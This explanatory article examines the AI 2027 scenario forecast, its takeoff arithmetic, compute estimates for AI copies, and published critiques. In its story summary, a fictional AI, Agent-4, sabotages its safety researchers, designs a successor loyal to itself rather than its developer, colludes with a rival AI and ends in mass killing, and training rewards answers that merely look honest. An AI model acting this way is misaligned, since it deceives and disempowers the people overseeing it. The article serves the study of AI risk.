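# Fast takeoff and superintelligence assumptions in AI forecasting scenarios

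## Scenario forecasts and the assumptions behind them

A scenario forecast is a dated, detailed story of one possible future, often backed by numerical models. The best-known example in artificial intelligence is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company from the unreliable AI assistants of mid-2025 to superintelligence in December 2027. Superintelligence means AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Forecasters use "takeoff" for the period between AI that can do all the coding in AI research and superintelligence. A takeoff is fast if it lasts about a year or less, and the one in *AI 2027* lasts nine months.

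Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a similar, shorter forecast in 2021. He left the company in 2024 and then founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, he, Lifland, Larsen and Dean supplied the content, and Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote it to make it readable. The scenario reached a large audience. In July 2026, when the same group published a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance had read the scenario.

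### What happens in the story

The fictional company OpenBrain stands in for whichever American laboratory is ahead, and DeepCent for its main Chinese rival. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that is good at AI research, because faster research should widen its lead. By early 2026, its AI assistants have made its work on algorithms 50% faster. Early in 2027, China steals the current model, Agent-2, which tightens the race and draws in the US government. In March, the next model, Agent-3, takes over coding. By September, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain is running hundreds of thousands of copies of it.

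Agent-4 also has goals that nobody at OpenBrain intended. Its training rewarded success at tasks, and the graders could not tell honest answers from answers that only looked honest, except on a narrow range of checkable questions. OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. The story splits into two versions when a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the system.

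In the AI Futures Project's race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests rather than OpenBrain's, and within a few months most senior US government officials trust Agent-5 for advice. American and Chinese AIs then run a robot-building boom and negotiate a peace treaty that is really a bargain between the AIs. In 2030, their joint successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

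In the slowdown ending, the vote is 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, returns to a weaker model that reasons in readable English, and builds more trustworthy successors from it. The US and China reach a treaty, and a small committee of executives and officials controls the AIs. The AI Futures Project still has superintelligence arrive in April 2028, four months later than in the race ending and thirteen months after automated coding. The two endings differ over who controls the AI but assume it improves at nearly the same speed, so a reader who doubts that speed has reason to doubt both.

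### Why a story is not a probability distribution

A probability distribution over dates gives the chance that an event happens in each year, but leaves out the causes. A scenario forecast describes a single path and its causes, but gets most of the details wrong. Lifland defended that tradeoff in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 episode of a podcast on AI safety research. He told the host, Daniel Filan, that many people had said an AI takeover could happen, but few had worked out what one would look like. A concrete story gives critics specific claims to dispute, and it holds a wide audience better than an abstract argument does.

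The AI Futures Project wrote its scenario one period at a time, asking what would happen next until it reached an ending. It then discarded the draft and started again, repeating this many times. The project also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

A scenario built from the likeliest event at every step can understate how much upheaval to expect, as Lifland explained on the AXRP podcast. Suppose some drastic event has a 3% chance of happening each month. The likeliest story for any given month leaves it out, so the full scenario never includes it, even though the chance of at least one such event over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. Lifland and his coauthors therefore aimed for a plausible overall amount of upheaval and accepted that each particular event was unlikely. He put the probability of the specific goals they gave the AIs at perhaps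 10% or 20%.

Critics warn that vivid detail can make a scenario seem more probable than it is. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compared the scenario to a psychology experiment in which people judge a detailed description more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. He also supposed that the dark ending needs eight separate developments, gave each a 5% chance, and multiplied them to get about 4 in 100 billion. The warning about detail is fair, but the calculation is weak because the 5% figure is arbitrary and the developments are not independent. AI that can automate research makes most of the later ones more likely. If each had an 80% chance given those before it, the product would be about 17%. The improbability of one exact path also doesn't settle the odds of superintelligence by a given date, since many other paths could lead there. The AI Futures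 Project itself has written that any forecast this specific "will inevitably be inaccurate".

Some groups write several scenarios without predicting any of them. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the European think tank CFG, has five. They differ in whether automated research makes progress fast or gradual, and in whether one actor dominates development or many compete. CFG describes them as "not predictive". *AI 2027*, by contrast, states predictive accuracy as its goal, so it is reasonable to judge it by its accuracy.

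### What the year in the title meant

When the scenario was published, its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. It was not their median, the date by which they thought the chance reached 50%. For example, a forecaster might give an event a 5% chance of happening in 2026, 18% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spread the rest over later decades. The most likely year is then 2027, but the median falls in 2030, and the chance that the event happens by the end of 2027 is only 23%.

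The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the April 2025 medians for AGI as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. The group wrote the post because several newspapers had compared the old most likely year with new medians, which exaggerated how much the forecasts had changed, though the medians did move later during 2025. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the project began. The scenario was largely written by the time his median moved later, and Alexander admitted in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027 partly because changing it would be annoying. He suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" case, faster than about four in five possible futures.

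The AI Futures Project presented an early arrival date, but the pace of its takeoff was roughly the group's median guess. That takeoff runs from AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to AI that beats all humans at everything. The group thought it could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster than the 2027 pace, a range of about ten weeks to five years. A critic who shows that 2027 is too soon has therefore not yet addressed the pace of the takeoff.

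The AI Futures Project was less confident about the later parts of its scenario. It based the events through the end of 2026 mostly on extending existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. It thought April 2027, just after coding is automated, was the last point where the scenario came anywhere close to a robust prediction, and nearly all of the takeoff happens after that.

### Training, running and copying a model

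A modern AI model is a neural network that stores what it has learned in its weights, a very large set of numbers. Developers set the weights by training the network first to predict text, roughly an internet's worth of it, then to follow instructions, and then to succeed at tasks such as writing working code. Training takes an enormous amount of computing, which developers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single additions or multiplications. The AI Futures Project put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that of the fictional Agent-1 at 200 times as much.

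Training an AI model produces a file. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland put the file for Agent-3 at about ten terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive and is therefore possible for a spy to steal. To run the model, a company loads the file onto chips and gives it a task. The company can run as many copies at once as its chips allow, each on a different task, whereas training a human expert produces only one worker.

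Rough arithmetic shows why that number is large. By a common rule of thumb, processing a word in training takes about three times as much computing as processing one when the model runs. If a company trains a model on ten trillion words in 100 days, the same chips could run the model over about thirty trillion words in the next 100 days. At ten words a second, the figure AI 2027 uses for human thinking speed, one copy would process about 86 million words in that time. The chips could therefore support some 350,000 copies thinking at human speed. Real systems support fewer because chips generate text less efficiently than they train on it, but training a model takes so much more computing than running one copy that the number would still be large.

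AI progress comes from both chips and software. More and better chips let a company train larger models and run more copies, while better algorithms and training methods get more capability out of the same chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of past progress to each. AIs doing research could speed up software within weeks, whereas new chip factories take years, so the takeoff in the scenario comes almost entirely from software. The split also limits how much automation speeds up progress at first. If software improves ten times faster while chips improve at the old rate, overall progress is about 5.5 times faster, the average of 10 and 1.

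### Arrival, takeoff and workforce

Readers of AI 2027 often conflate three quantities: the date when AI automates coding (forecasts of such dates are called timelines), the length of the takeoff that follows, and the size of the AI workforce. Workforce size is described by two numbers, how many copies run and how fast each one works.

Arrival date and takeoff speed can vary separately. Someone might expect automated coding in 2040 and superintelligence six months later, or automated coding in 2027 and superintelligence in 2045. But Lifland thinks early arrival and fast takeoff go together to some degree. He told AXRP that if automating coding needs little extra computing and few new ideas, the remaining steps probably need less as well.

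Subtracting one median date from another does not give the median length of a takeoff. In early 2026, Lifland's median dates for automated coding and AGI were about 2032 and 2035, three years apart, but his median for the gap itself was around fifteen months. The wait for automated coding and the wait from there to AGI both have a long tail of very slow outcomes, so the median of the total wait is longer than the sum of the two medians.

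A thousand AI copies working at human speed and ten working at a hundred times human speed do the same total amount of work per day, but the faster copies finish sequential tasks sooner. If a project consists of steps that each depend on the one before and take 100 days at human speed, the thousand copies still need 100 days, while the ten fast ones need one day. Either group can handle a project that splits into many separate pieces. AI 2027 assumes both large numbers and high speed, with 200,000 copies at 30 times human speed when coding is first automated.

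### How much the models shaped the story

The AI 2027 website has supplements with numerical forecasts of computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. Lifland told AXRP that the story was only partly written from these forecasts. The forecast of computing power came early and went more or less straight into the story. So did the work on AI goals, where the authors listed several hypotheses and used the one they thought most likely.

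The forecasts of timelines and takeoff came later. By then, moving the story to 2028 or 2029, or making the takeoff twice as fast or twice as slow, would have required extensive rewriting, and the authors made few changes. The takeoff forecast did affect the spacing between milestones, such as the gap between automated coding and automated research. Otherwise, Lifland said, the two forecasts mainly explained the authors' reasoning.

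A model built to explain a judgement its authors already held is poor independent evidence for that judgement, even if every equation in it is sound. It also means that a mistake in the model does not by itself discredit the story. Lifland acknowledged that the timelines model gave too large a boost to progress from AI-assisted research before coding was fully automated. The models had little influence on the dates in the story, but they did have some on what the authors believed. The AI Futures Project records that early versions of the timelines work helped to push Kokotajlo's median later and pulled Lifland's earlier. The better test of AI 2027 is to examine the support for each of its assumptions separately.

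### The chain of assumptions

Those assumptions form a chain that starts with computing power. The stock of chips determines how many copies of a model can run and how fast. The copies do research, but experiments need chips too, so a hundred times more researchers will not produce a hundred times more progress. Faster research then has to improve AI's research ability enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. If it does, progress accelerates and superintelligence follows within months. The last assumption is that superintelligence gains power over other systems, including computers it might break into and governments and factories that come to depend on it.

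Even if an early assumption is weak, the takeoff could still end in superintelligence. Fewer copies, or more time spent waiting for experiments, might only stretch it from one year to five. The plot depends more on a fast takeoff. In October 2027, OpenBrain's committee faces its choice with DeepCent two months behind and no time to determine Agent-4's goals. The committee is in that position only because the takeoff happens over months.

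## How AI 2027 gets from automated coding to superintelligence in a year

A short calculation supports the scenario's fast takeoff. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) divides the takeoff into three gaps between four milestones. For each gap, it estimates how long human researchers would need to cross it without AI help and how many times faster the work would go with AI. Dividing the human time by the speed-up gives the calendar time. For example, a gap that would take humans three years takes about seven months if AI makes research five times faster.

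The calculation starts with automated coding in March 2027, as in the story. It holds the computing power for training fixed, so all the progress comes from better software. Under these assumptions, the median forecast for superintelligence was April 2028, four months later than in the story. The forecast gave an 80% chance that the date would fall between June 2027 and some time after 2100.

### The four milestones

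A superhuman coder does the coding in AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster and in many copies. By Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition, the company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder. Those tasks include building and debugging experiments, but not deciding which experiments to run.

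A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) meets the same standard for the whole job, including choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Until one exists, human scientists set the direction and manage teams of AI coders.

AI 2027 defines a superintelligent AI researcher as one that is vastly better than the best human researcher, where "vastly" depends on the spread of ability inside a leading AI company. If the company's best researcher is three times as good as its median one, a superintelligent AI researcher has to be three times three, or nine, times as good as the company's best researcher.

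The standard for superintelligence (ASI) is similar but covers every cognitive task. In each profession, the gap between the ASI and the best human must be twice the gap between the best human and the median professional.

### What the multipliers mean

The progress multiplier is how much AI speeds up software progress. At a multiplier of 5, a company improves its algorithms as much in one week with AI as it would in five weeks without it. Both cases start from the same knowledge and use the same chips, so the multiplier doesn't account for discoveries getting harder over time. The human-only estimates cover that instead.

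Kokotajlo and Lifland chose multipliers of 5 for the superhuman coder, 25 for the superhuman AI researcher, 250 for the superintelligent AI researcher and 2,000 for superintelligence. They based the first two on guesses about individual speed-ups and small surveys of AI researchers.

AI 2027 extrapolates the two larger figures from one survey answer, far beyond the human range. Its authors asked friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much better the best researchers at their company were than the median ones. The median answer implied that research would go 3.25 times faster if everyone had the best researcher's taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and reading their results. AI 2027 places a superintelligent AI researcher above the best human by twice the gap between the median and best researchers. Since 3.25 squared is roughly 10, its multiplier is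 25 × 10, or 250. The same reasoning would have given superintelligence a multiplier of about 4,400, but AI 2027 reduces it to 2,000 to allow for expected diminishing returns.

AI 2027 supplies these multipliers as inputs to the simulation, one for each milestone, so the simulation does not calculate how much a better AI researcher speeds up research. Because the model assumes this acceleration, it cannot also be evidence for it.

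### From coder to researcher

To estimate the human-only time, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagined a company that has built a superhuman coder but may not use it for research. The company keeps the same staff and the same chips, and it cannot train a model with more computing than the coder took. They considered four possibilities for how long its staff would need to build a superhuman AI researcher:

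- No time at all (15% likely). The coder turns out to be a superhuman researcher already. People are poor at guessing which skills machines will find hard, and great engineers and great scientists may differ mostly in what they know.
- About two years (25%). The coder lacks some research skills but can learn them from new training tasks that need no extra computing.
- About five years (30%). The new training tasks need much more computing, for example because they involve teams of AIs running large projects. With the chips fixed, the staff first have to make training more efficient.
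- About five years (30%). The missing skills need a scientific advance, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples, or a way to train AI on work that is hard to grade.

The authors combined the last three into one distribution with a median of four years and an 80% range of 1.5 to 10.

AI 2027 gives little support for its claim that a scientific obstacle would take years rather than decades to overcome. Its main evidence is how quickly game-playing AI advanced from AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, to EfficientZero, which learns from much less play. But games have scores, and it is much harder to check whether a piece of research matters. AI 2027 itself gives that difficulty as a reason the obstacle might exist.

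AI 2027 has a better argument that depends on the early date. Most obstacles that would rule out a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would probably also rule out a superhuman coder that year, so if the coder has arrived by then, the remaining obstacles are probably modest. This reasoning would be weaker if the coder arrived in 2035, so the four-year estimate should not be applied to later dates.

### Where 19 and 95 years come from

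Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed diminishing returns for the step from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher. In their model, each doubling of the total research effort spent on AI software to date multiplies the value of AI research labour by the same factor, so each further improvement takes more effort than the one before.

AI 2027 measures effort in years of research at the 2025 pace. It estimates that the world will have spent about 10 such years when AI first matches the median researcher at a leading company. Humans would need about 5 more years to reach the superhuman AI researcher, which is as good as the company's best. Going from median to best would therefore raise total effort from 10 years to 15, or by a factor of 1.5.

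A superintelligent AI researcher is two steps of that size above the best human, so total effort has to grow by 1.5 twice:

15 × 1.5² − 15 = 18.75, or about 19 years.

The result depends heavily on the 5-year estimate, which has an 80% range of 1 to 25 years. The formula gives 11 × 1.1² − 11, or 2.3 years, at the low end and 35 × 3.5² − 35, or about 390 years, at the high end. The published range is 2.3 to 380 years, so nearly all of it comes from uncertainty about that estimate.

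AI 2027 applies the same rule to the last gap, from superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence. It measures this gap in jumps the size of the previous one, each of which multiplies total effort by 2.25. It allows about three-quarters of a jump because superintelligence has to outdo a whole profession, and the gap between the median and the best is wider across a profession than within a leading AI company. It adds half a jump for extending the AI's superiority from AI research to all other cognitive tasks, then raises the total from 1.25 jumps to 1.5.

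Putting those medians into the formula gives 33.75 × 2.25^1.5 − 33.75, or about 80 years. The simulation draws from the full range of each input and has a median of 95 years, with an 80% range of 2.4 to 1,000,000 years. The range is so wide because the number of jumps is an exponent. At 7.5 jumps, the top of the range for that input, the gap takes nearly 15,000 human years even with the other inputs at their medians. AI 2027 says the million-year figure is probably too high, but that progress on a fixed stock of chips could conceivably slow dramatically before superintelligence.

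The half jump for every other cognitive task is one of the boldest assumptions in the forecast. It takes an AI that is brilliant at AI research and, with a multiplier of 250 or more, makes it better than any human at medicine, persuasion and military planning in a few weeks. AI 2027 predicts that most research skills will transfer to other fields, especially if the AI also trains on general skills. Someone who thinks those fields need their own data and practical experience could accept the rest of the forecast and still reject superintelligence within a year.

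### The arithmetic

The multiplier rises between milestones because AI keeps improving. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed it rises exponentially, so equal amounts of progress multiply it by the same factor. Halfway from coder (5) to researcher (25), the multiplier is about 11, the square root of 5 × 25.

Suppose a gap would take humans T years, and the multiplier rises from a at the start to b at the end. After p human years' worth of progress, it is a × (b/a)^(p/T). Each small piece of progress takes its human time divided by the multiplier at that point. Adding up the pieces gives the calendar time:

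T × (1 − a/b) / (a × ln(b/a)), where ln is the natural logarithm.

From coder to researcher, this is 4 × 0.8 / (5 × 1.609), or about 0.40 years. The other gaps work the same way:

| Starting milestone | Multiplier | Human-only years to the next milestone (80% range) | Calendar years by the formula | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 (1.5 to 10), plus a 15% chance of 0 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
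| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | – | – | – |

The formula's total is 0.86 years, or about ten months. For the step from coder to researcher, it gives a longer time than the simulation because it leaves out the 15% chance that the gap is zero. Including that chance lowers the median human time to about 3.3 years and the calendar time to 0.33 years. The published median for the whole takeoff is thirteen months, longer than the formula's total, because the very slow outcomes in each gap raise the median of the sum.

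AI 2027 gives an 80% range of 0.04 to 56 years for the gap from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher, but the 56 looks like a typing error, because the formula gives 5.9. The 80% range of dates for the superintelligent AI researcher also ends in 2034, which could not be right if this gap alone had a 10% chance of lasting more than 56 years.

In the table, the human-only time grows about fivefold from one gap to the next, while the multiplier at the start of each gap grows fivefold and then tenfold. The takeoff speeds up toward the end because AI's contribution grows faster than the difficulty of the research. In AI 2027's terms, this corresponds to a returns parameter r of about 4, meaning that AI research ability doubles four times for each doubling of total effort.

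### What happens when the inputs change

Because the formula is simple, it is easy to see which inputs matter. These are the results for the whole takeoff when one assumption changes and the others keep their median values:

| Change | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| None | 10 months |
| Every multiplier is half as large | 21 months |
| Every gap takes humans twice as long | 21 months |
| The multiplier stays flat within each gap and jumps at each milestone | 23 months |
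| The multiplier stops rising at 250 | 13 months |
| The multiplier stops rising at 25 | 5 years |
| The multiplier stays at 5 | 24 years |

If the multipliers are half as large as assumed, takeoff still takes less than two years. The highest multipliers matter little, since stopping at 250 adds less than three months. This is consistent with Kokotajlo and Lifland's statement that the story would go basically the same if the multiplier levelled off at 1,000. But a fast takeoff requires the multiplier to keep rising well past 25. If automated researchers reach a limit there, perhaps because they have to wait for experiments, reaching superintelligence takes five years.

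The length of the takeoff also depends on the diminishing-returns estimate. If humans would need 10 years rather than 5 to get from an AI that matches the median researcher to one that matches the best, the next two gaps grow to 60 and 560 human years. The takeoff then lasts about 27 months, even if the gap from coder to researcher stays at four years.

The published ranges leave out some of this uncertainty. The simulation treats each multiplier as an exact number, although one of AI 2027's methods for estimating the superhuman AI researcher's multiplier gave a 90% range of 8 to 139. If the two later multipliers scale with it, the takeoff lasts about two years at a multiplier of 8 and less than four months at 139. AI 2027 lists this as a limitation, along with the simulation's assumption that computing power doesn't grow. Growth in computing power would make the takeoff faster.

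### How much of this is judgement

Nearly every input is a judgement, including the probabilities of the four cases, the 10 and 5 years of research effort, the number of jumps to superintelligence and the shape of the multiplier's rise. Surveys informed the multipliers, but some surveys had only a handful of respondents, and the questions concerned situations nobody had experienced. No one had data on an AI that does a researcher's whole job, let alone one that does it better than any human.

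Lifland told AXRP that the human-only years were probably the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. Kokotajlo supplied ideas for some of the estimates, and Lifland extended them to later milestones. They did not have time to estimate every input separately, so the forecast is closer to Kokotajlo's view than to Lifland's, though both found the overall results plausible.

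In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment, and involves high levels of uncertainty." They considered this unavoidable because there was not enough evidence to forecast takeoff speed by extrapolation alone.

That is a fair defence of making the forecast, but the calculation behind the one-year figure gives little reason to accept AI 2027's inputs. It shows that a reader who does accept them should expect a fast takeoff, and it shows which inputs to question.

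### The dispute over built-in acceleration

The sharpest argument about acceleration concerned the companion model in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which estimated when the superhuman coder would arrive. One version of the model extrapolates AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a human. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model, including the ways it made progress speed up.

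One assumption titotal criticized was that the time horizon might grow faster than exponentially. Lifland gave this a 45% probability, and the model represented it by making each doubling take 10% less time than the last. If the current doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in under four years whether it starts at 15 minutes or a few nanoseconds. titotal saw little reason to prefer this curve to others that fit the past equally well and give much later dates.

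Lifland argues that an AI better than humans at everything should succeed at tasks of any length, so growth in task length must eventually become faster than exponential. He also told AXRP that going from 100-year to 500-year tasks probably takes fewer new skills than going from one-minute to five-minute tasks. But he called the original 10% setting crude. His arguments support some acceleration eventually, but they do not show that it starts now or proceeds at that rate.

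titotal also pointed out that the model added a speed-up from AI-assisted research on top of every growth curve, so even the case labelled "exponential" accelerated. Run backwards, the speed-up equation implied that AI progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster.

A coding error explains much of that mismatch. Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed in December 2025 that they had meant to make the part of the multiplier above 1 grow exponentially, but the code applied the growth to the whole multiplier. For a multiplier rising from 1.1 to 8.5, the value at the halfway point should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. Extended back in time, the faulty version falls below 1, which would mean that earlier AI tools slowed research down. The error made the model's median date for the superhuman coder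 about nine months too early.

The model also mishandled diminishing returns. It assumed that an AI that doubled the speed of research would double the pace of progress seen in 2024, even though the easier discoveries would already have been made. Lifland's correction in May 2025 moved the median date 13 months later in one version of the model and 8 months later in the other.

Neither mistake changes the takeoff forecast much. Its human-only estimates already include diminishing returns, and its multipliers start at 5, where the coding error makes almost no difference. Correcting the error changes the time from coder to researcher from 0.40 to 0.41 years. These criticisms weaken the case for 2027 as the arrival date much more than the case for a one-year takeoff.

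titotal's broader complaint does apply to the takeoff. A model with many hand-picked inputs can produce almost any answer, and the takeoff forecast has no past trend to check the answer against. The reply in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* was that forecasters who do not model the future are left with intuition alone, and that intuition combined with a model is better. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has since replaced both forecasts. It put fully automated coding about three to five years later, largely because it assumed smaller speed-ups before that point.

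### Slower estimates

Forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, answered some of the same questions for the original supplement and expected a slower takeoff. Kokotajlo and Lifland reported that four of them estimated the time from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, with a combined median of 0.55 years, against the authors' 0.3. Three of them also estimated the time from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher, assuming the superhuman one arrived in 2027, and their median was one year, again against 0.3. Together, the two steps take about a year and a half at the FutureSearch medians and seven months at the authors'.

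FutureSearch's forecasters thought humans alone would need 11.5 years for the second step, compared with 19 in AI 2027, so they must have expected AI to help less. Covering 11.5 human years in one calendar year takes an average multiplier of about 12, whereas AI 2027's figures imply about 64. The FutureSearch estimates come from only three people, but they suggest that the disagreement is mainly about the multipliers. If the multiplier stayed near 12, the last 95 human years would take about eight calendar years.

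FutureSearch also expected the takeoff to start later. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz gave FutureSearch's median date for the superhuman coder as 2033, compared with 2028 for Jurkovic and 2030 for Lifland. FutureSearch's *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* attributes the later date to research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and likely government intervention.

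Lifland's estimate of the takeoff has also lengthened. He told AXRP that his median time from automated coding to superintelligence was two years, with about a one-in-five chance that it would take more than ten. But he was starting from a weaker system, one that can replace a company's human coders without being 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous. Some of the extra year may therefore be the time needed to get from that system to the superhuman coder of the original forecast.

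## How many copies could run, and how fast

AI 2027's multipliers assume a large workforce of AI researchers, and the size of that workforce depends on chips. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three-quarters of a word each. A chip running a model generates a certain number of tokens per second, which the company can divide among many slow copies or a few fast ones:

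copies = chips assigned × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per copy

AI 2027 counts chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave OpenBrain 10 million of these in 2027 and assigned 5% of them, or 500,000, to running AI researchers. They estimated that this would support 200,000 copies at about 400 tokens per second each. The copies would generate 80 million tokens per second between them, so each chip has to produce about 160:

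500,000 × 160 ÷ 400 = 200,000

At three-quarters of a word per token, 400 tokens per second is 300 words per second, so each copy thinks 30 times as fast as a human who thinks at ten words per second.

### What limits a chip's output

To generate a token, a chip reads the model's weights from memory and does arithmetic with them. Reading is usually slower, so a chip serving one copy at a time leaves most of its arithmetic power idle. If it serves many copies together, it can read the weights once and use them for the whole batch. A chip therefore produces the most tokens when it serves many users at once, as Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMAX AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* explains.

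Batch size depends on memory. Each copy needs space for a running record of the text it is working on, and the chip also has to read that record for every new token. A larger model takes up more memory and needs more reading and arithmetic per token, so the same chips can run fewer copies.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) gives an example based on a chip that the leading company might design for running models in 2027. The chip has the computing power of 100 H100s and 17.8 terabytes of memory, and it reads 720 terabytes per second, as much as 200 H100s. Dean assumed that the AI model has ten trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. At half a byte each, they fill 5 terabytes. After a reserve for other uses, 11 terabytes remain for the copies' records of the tokens they are processing. A record of 20,000 tokens takes 25 gigabytes, so 440 copies fit. To produce one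 new token for every copy, the chip reads all 16 terabytes, which it can do 45 times per second. A thousand of these chips would therefore run 440,000 copies, each at 45 tokens per second.

### Trading copies for speed

Forty-five tokens per second is only about three times human thinking speed. To go faster, the company can split each instance of the model across several chips, which read their parts at the same time, and have fewer copies share those chips. In Dean's fastest arrangement, ten copies share ten chips. Each copy then runs at 1,350 tokens per second, but 1,000 chips support only 1,000 copies.

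Dean's forecast for early 2027 lies between these extremes, with 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second on 4,000 chips. The same arithmetic gives this result if 300 copies share every four chips. Scaled to a thousand chips, the options are:

| Arrangement | Copies | Tokens per second per copy | Multiple of human speed | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 440 copies on each chip | 440,000 | 45 | 3 | 20 million |
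| 300 copies on every four chips | 75,000 | 230 | 17 | 17 million |
| 10 copies on every ten chips | 1,000 | 1,350 | 100 | 1.4 million |

Raising the speed from 45 to 230 tokens per second reduces total output by about 13%. Raising it further to 1,350 cuts the remaining output by more than 90%. A company would accept that loss only for work that has to happen in sequence. These figures assume that chips exchange data without delay. Dean did not fully model such delays but thought they would make little difference.

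AIs can also run faster on chips with much faster memory. Cerebras makes a chip the size of a dinner plate that reads data about 5,800 times as fast as an H100. But it holds only 44 gigabytes, so Dean's ten-trillion-parameter model would need more than a hundred of them just to hold its weights. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought OpenBrain might use a few such chips to run a small group of AIs at up to 2,000 tokens per second.

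### Why 200,000 copies count as 50,000 agents

The AI 2027 scenario treats 200,000 copies of Agent-3 as equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times. There are fewer coders than copies because one agent can use several copies at once. Some copies might attempt the same task so that the agent can keep the best result, while others handle smaller parts of it. An AI that thinks 30 times as fast as a human may not finish tasks 30 times as fast, because it can waste effort on mistakes. The extra copies help make up the difference. The standard for a superhuman coder is 30 agents per human researcher, so 50,000 would be enough for a staff of about 1,700.

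AI 2027 is inconsistent about how many copies each agent uses. Dividing 200,000 copies among 50,000 agents gives four each, but a footnote says roughly eight, which would leave only 25,000 agents.

Evidence from real models suggests that either figure is reasonable. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), Denain, Ho and Sevilla of the research institute Epoch AI used software tasks from METR, a group that measures AI capabilities. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a task that takes a human an hour. An AI 2027 agent would have two minutes for such a task, enough for four copies at 400 tokens per second to generate 192,000 tokens, or eight to generate 384,000, both within GPT-5's range. At GPT-5's rates, AI 2027's 80 million tokens per second would support between about 10,000 and 96,000 agents. Research tasks that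 take humans months may need more tokens per hour of human work, because an agent has more to check and more chances to go wrong.

### A million superintelligent copies

Dean expected the leading company to be running about a million superintelligent copies by the end of 2027, using 6% of its computing power. Each would think at 50 times human speed, or 500 words per second. Dean's quarterly table lists 600,000 copies for the same period, each running at 430 tokens per second, or about 32 times human speed. The million copies would generate 2.6 times as many tokens in total as the copies in the table.

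A million copies at 500 words per second would generate about 670 million tokens per second, nearly ten times as many as Dean's workforce of early 2027. The number of chips assigned to them grows only 2.5-fold, from 400,000 to 1 million H100-equivalents, so each chip must also produce almost four times as many tokens. Without that improvement, the million copies would use about a quarter of the company's computing power instead of 6%.

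Most of the improvement has to come from a smaller model. Dean assumed that the most capable model would shrink from ten trillion parameters to two trillion in 2027, while improving from the level of a median human researcher to vast superintelligence. Companies already make models smaller by distillation, training a small model to imitate a large one. Dean also argued that the human brain is roughly equivalent to a one-trillion-parameter model and is probably far from the limits of efficiency. If so, a two-trillion-parameter model could be superintelligent, but that is no reason to expect anyone to find one within nine months.

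Prices give some idea of how fast efficiency improves. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling thirteenfold per year. If efficiency improves at that rate, a fivefold gain takes seven or eight months. Running March's superhuman coder five times more cheaply by December would therefore be normal, but AI 2027 requires the same saving on a model that has also become superintelligent.

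More capable models have often been larger. Dean's figure of ten trillion parameters comes from scaling up an estimate for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, by roughly the square root of the growth in training computation. The chips that Dean assigned would run about 260,000 copies of the superintelligent model at 50 times human speed if it still had ten trillion parameters, but about 50,000 if it had 50 trillion.

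A superintelligence might also need to reason at greater length. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that if better performance requires more computing per request, a company can run fewer copies at once. The first human-level systems might then cost many orders of magnitude more to run than weaker ones. If each problem takes ten times as many tokens, a million copies solve only as many problems as 100,000 would have with the shorter reasoning.

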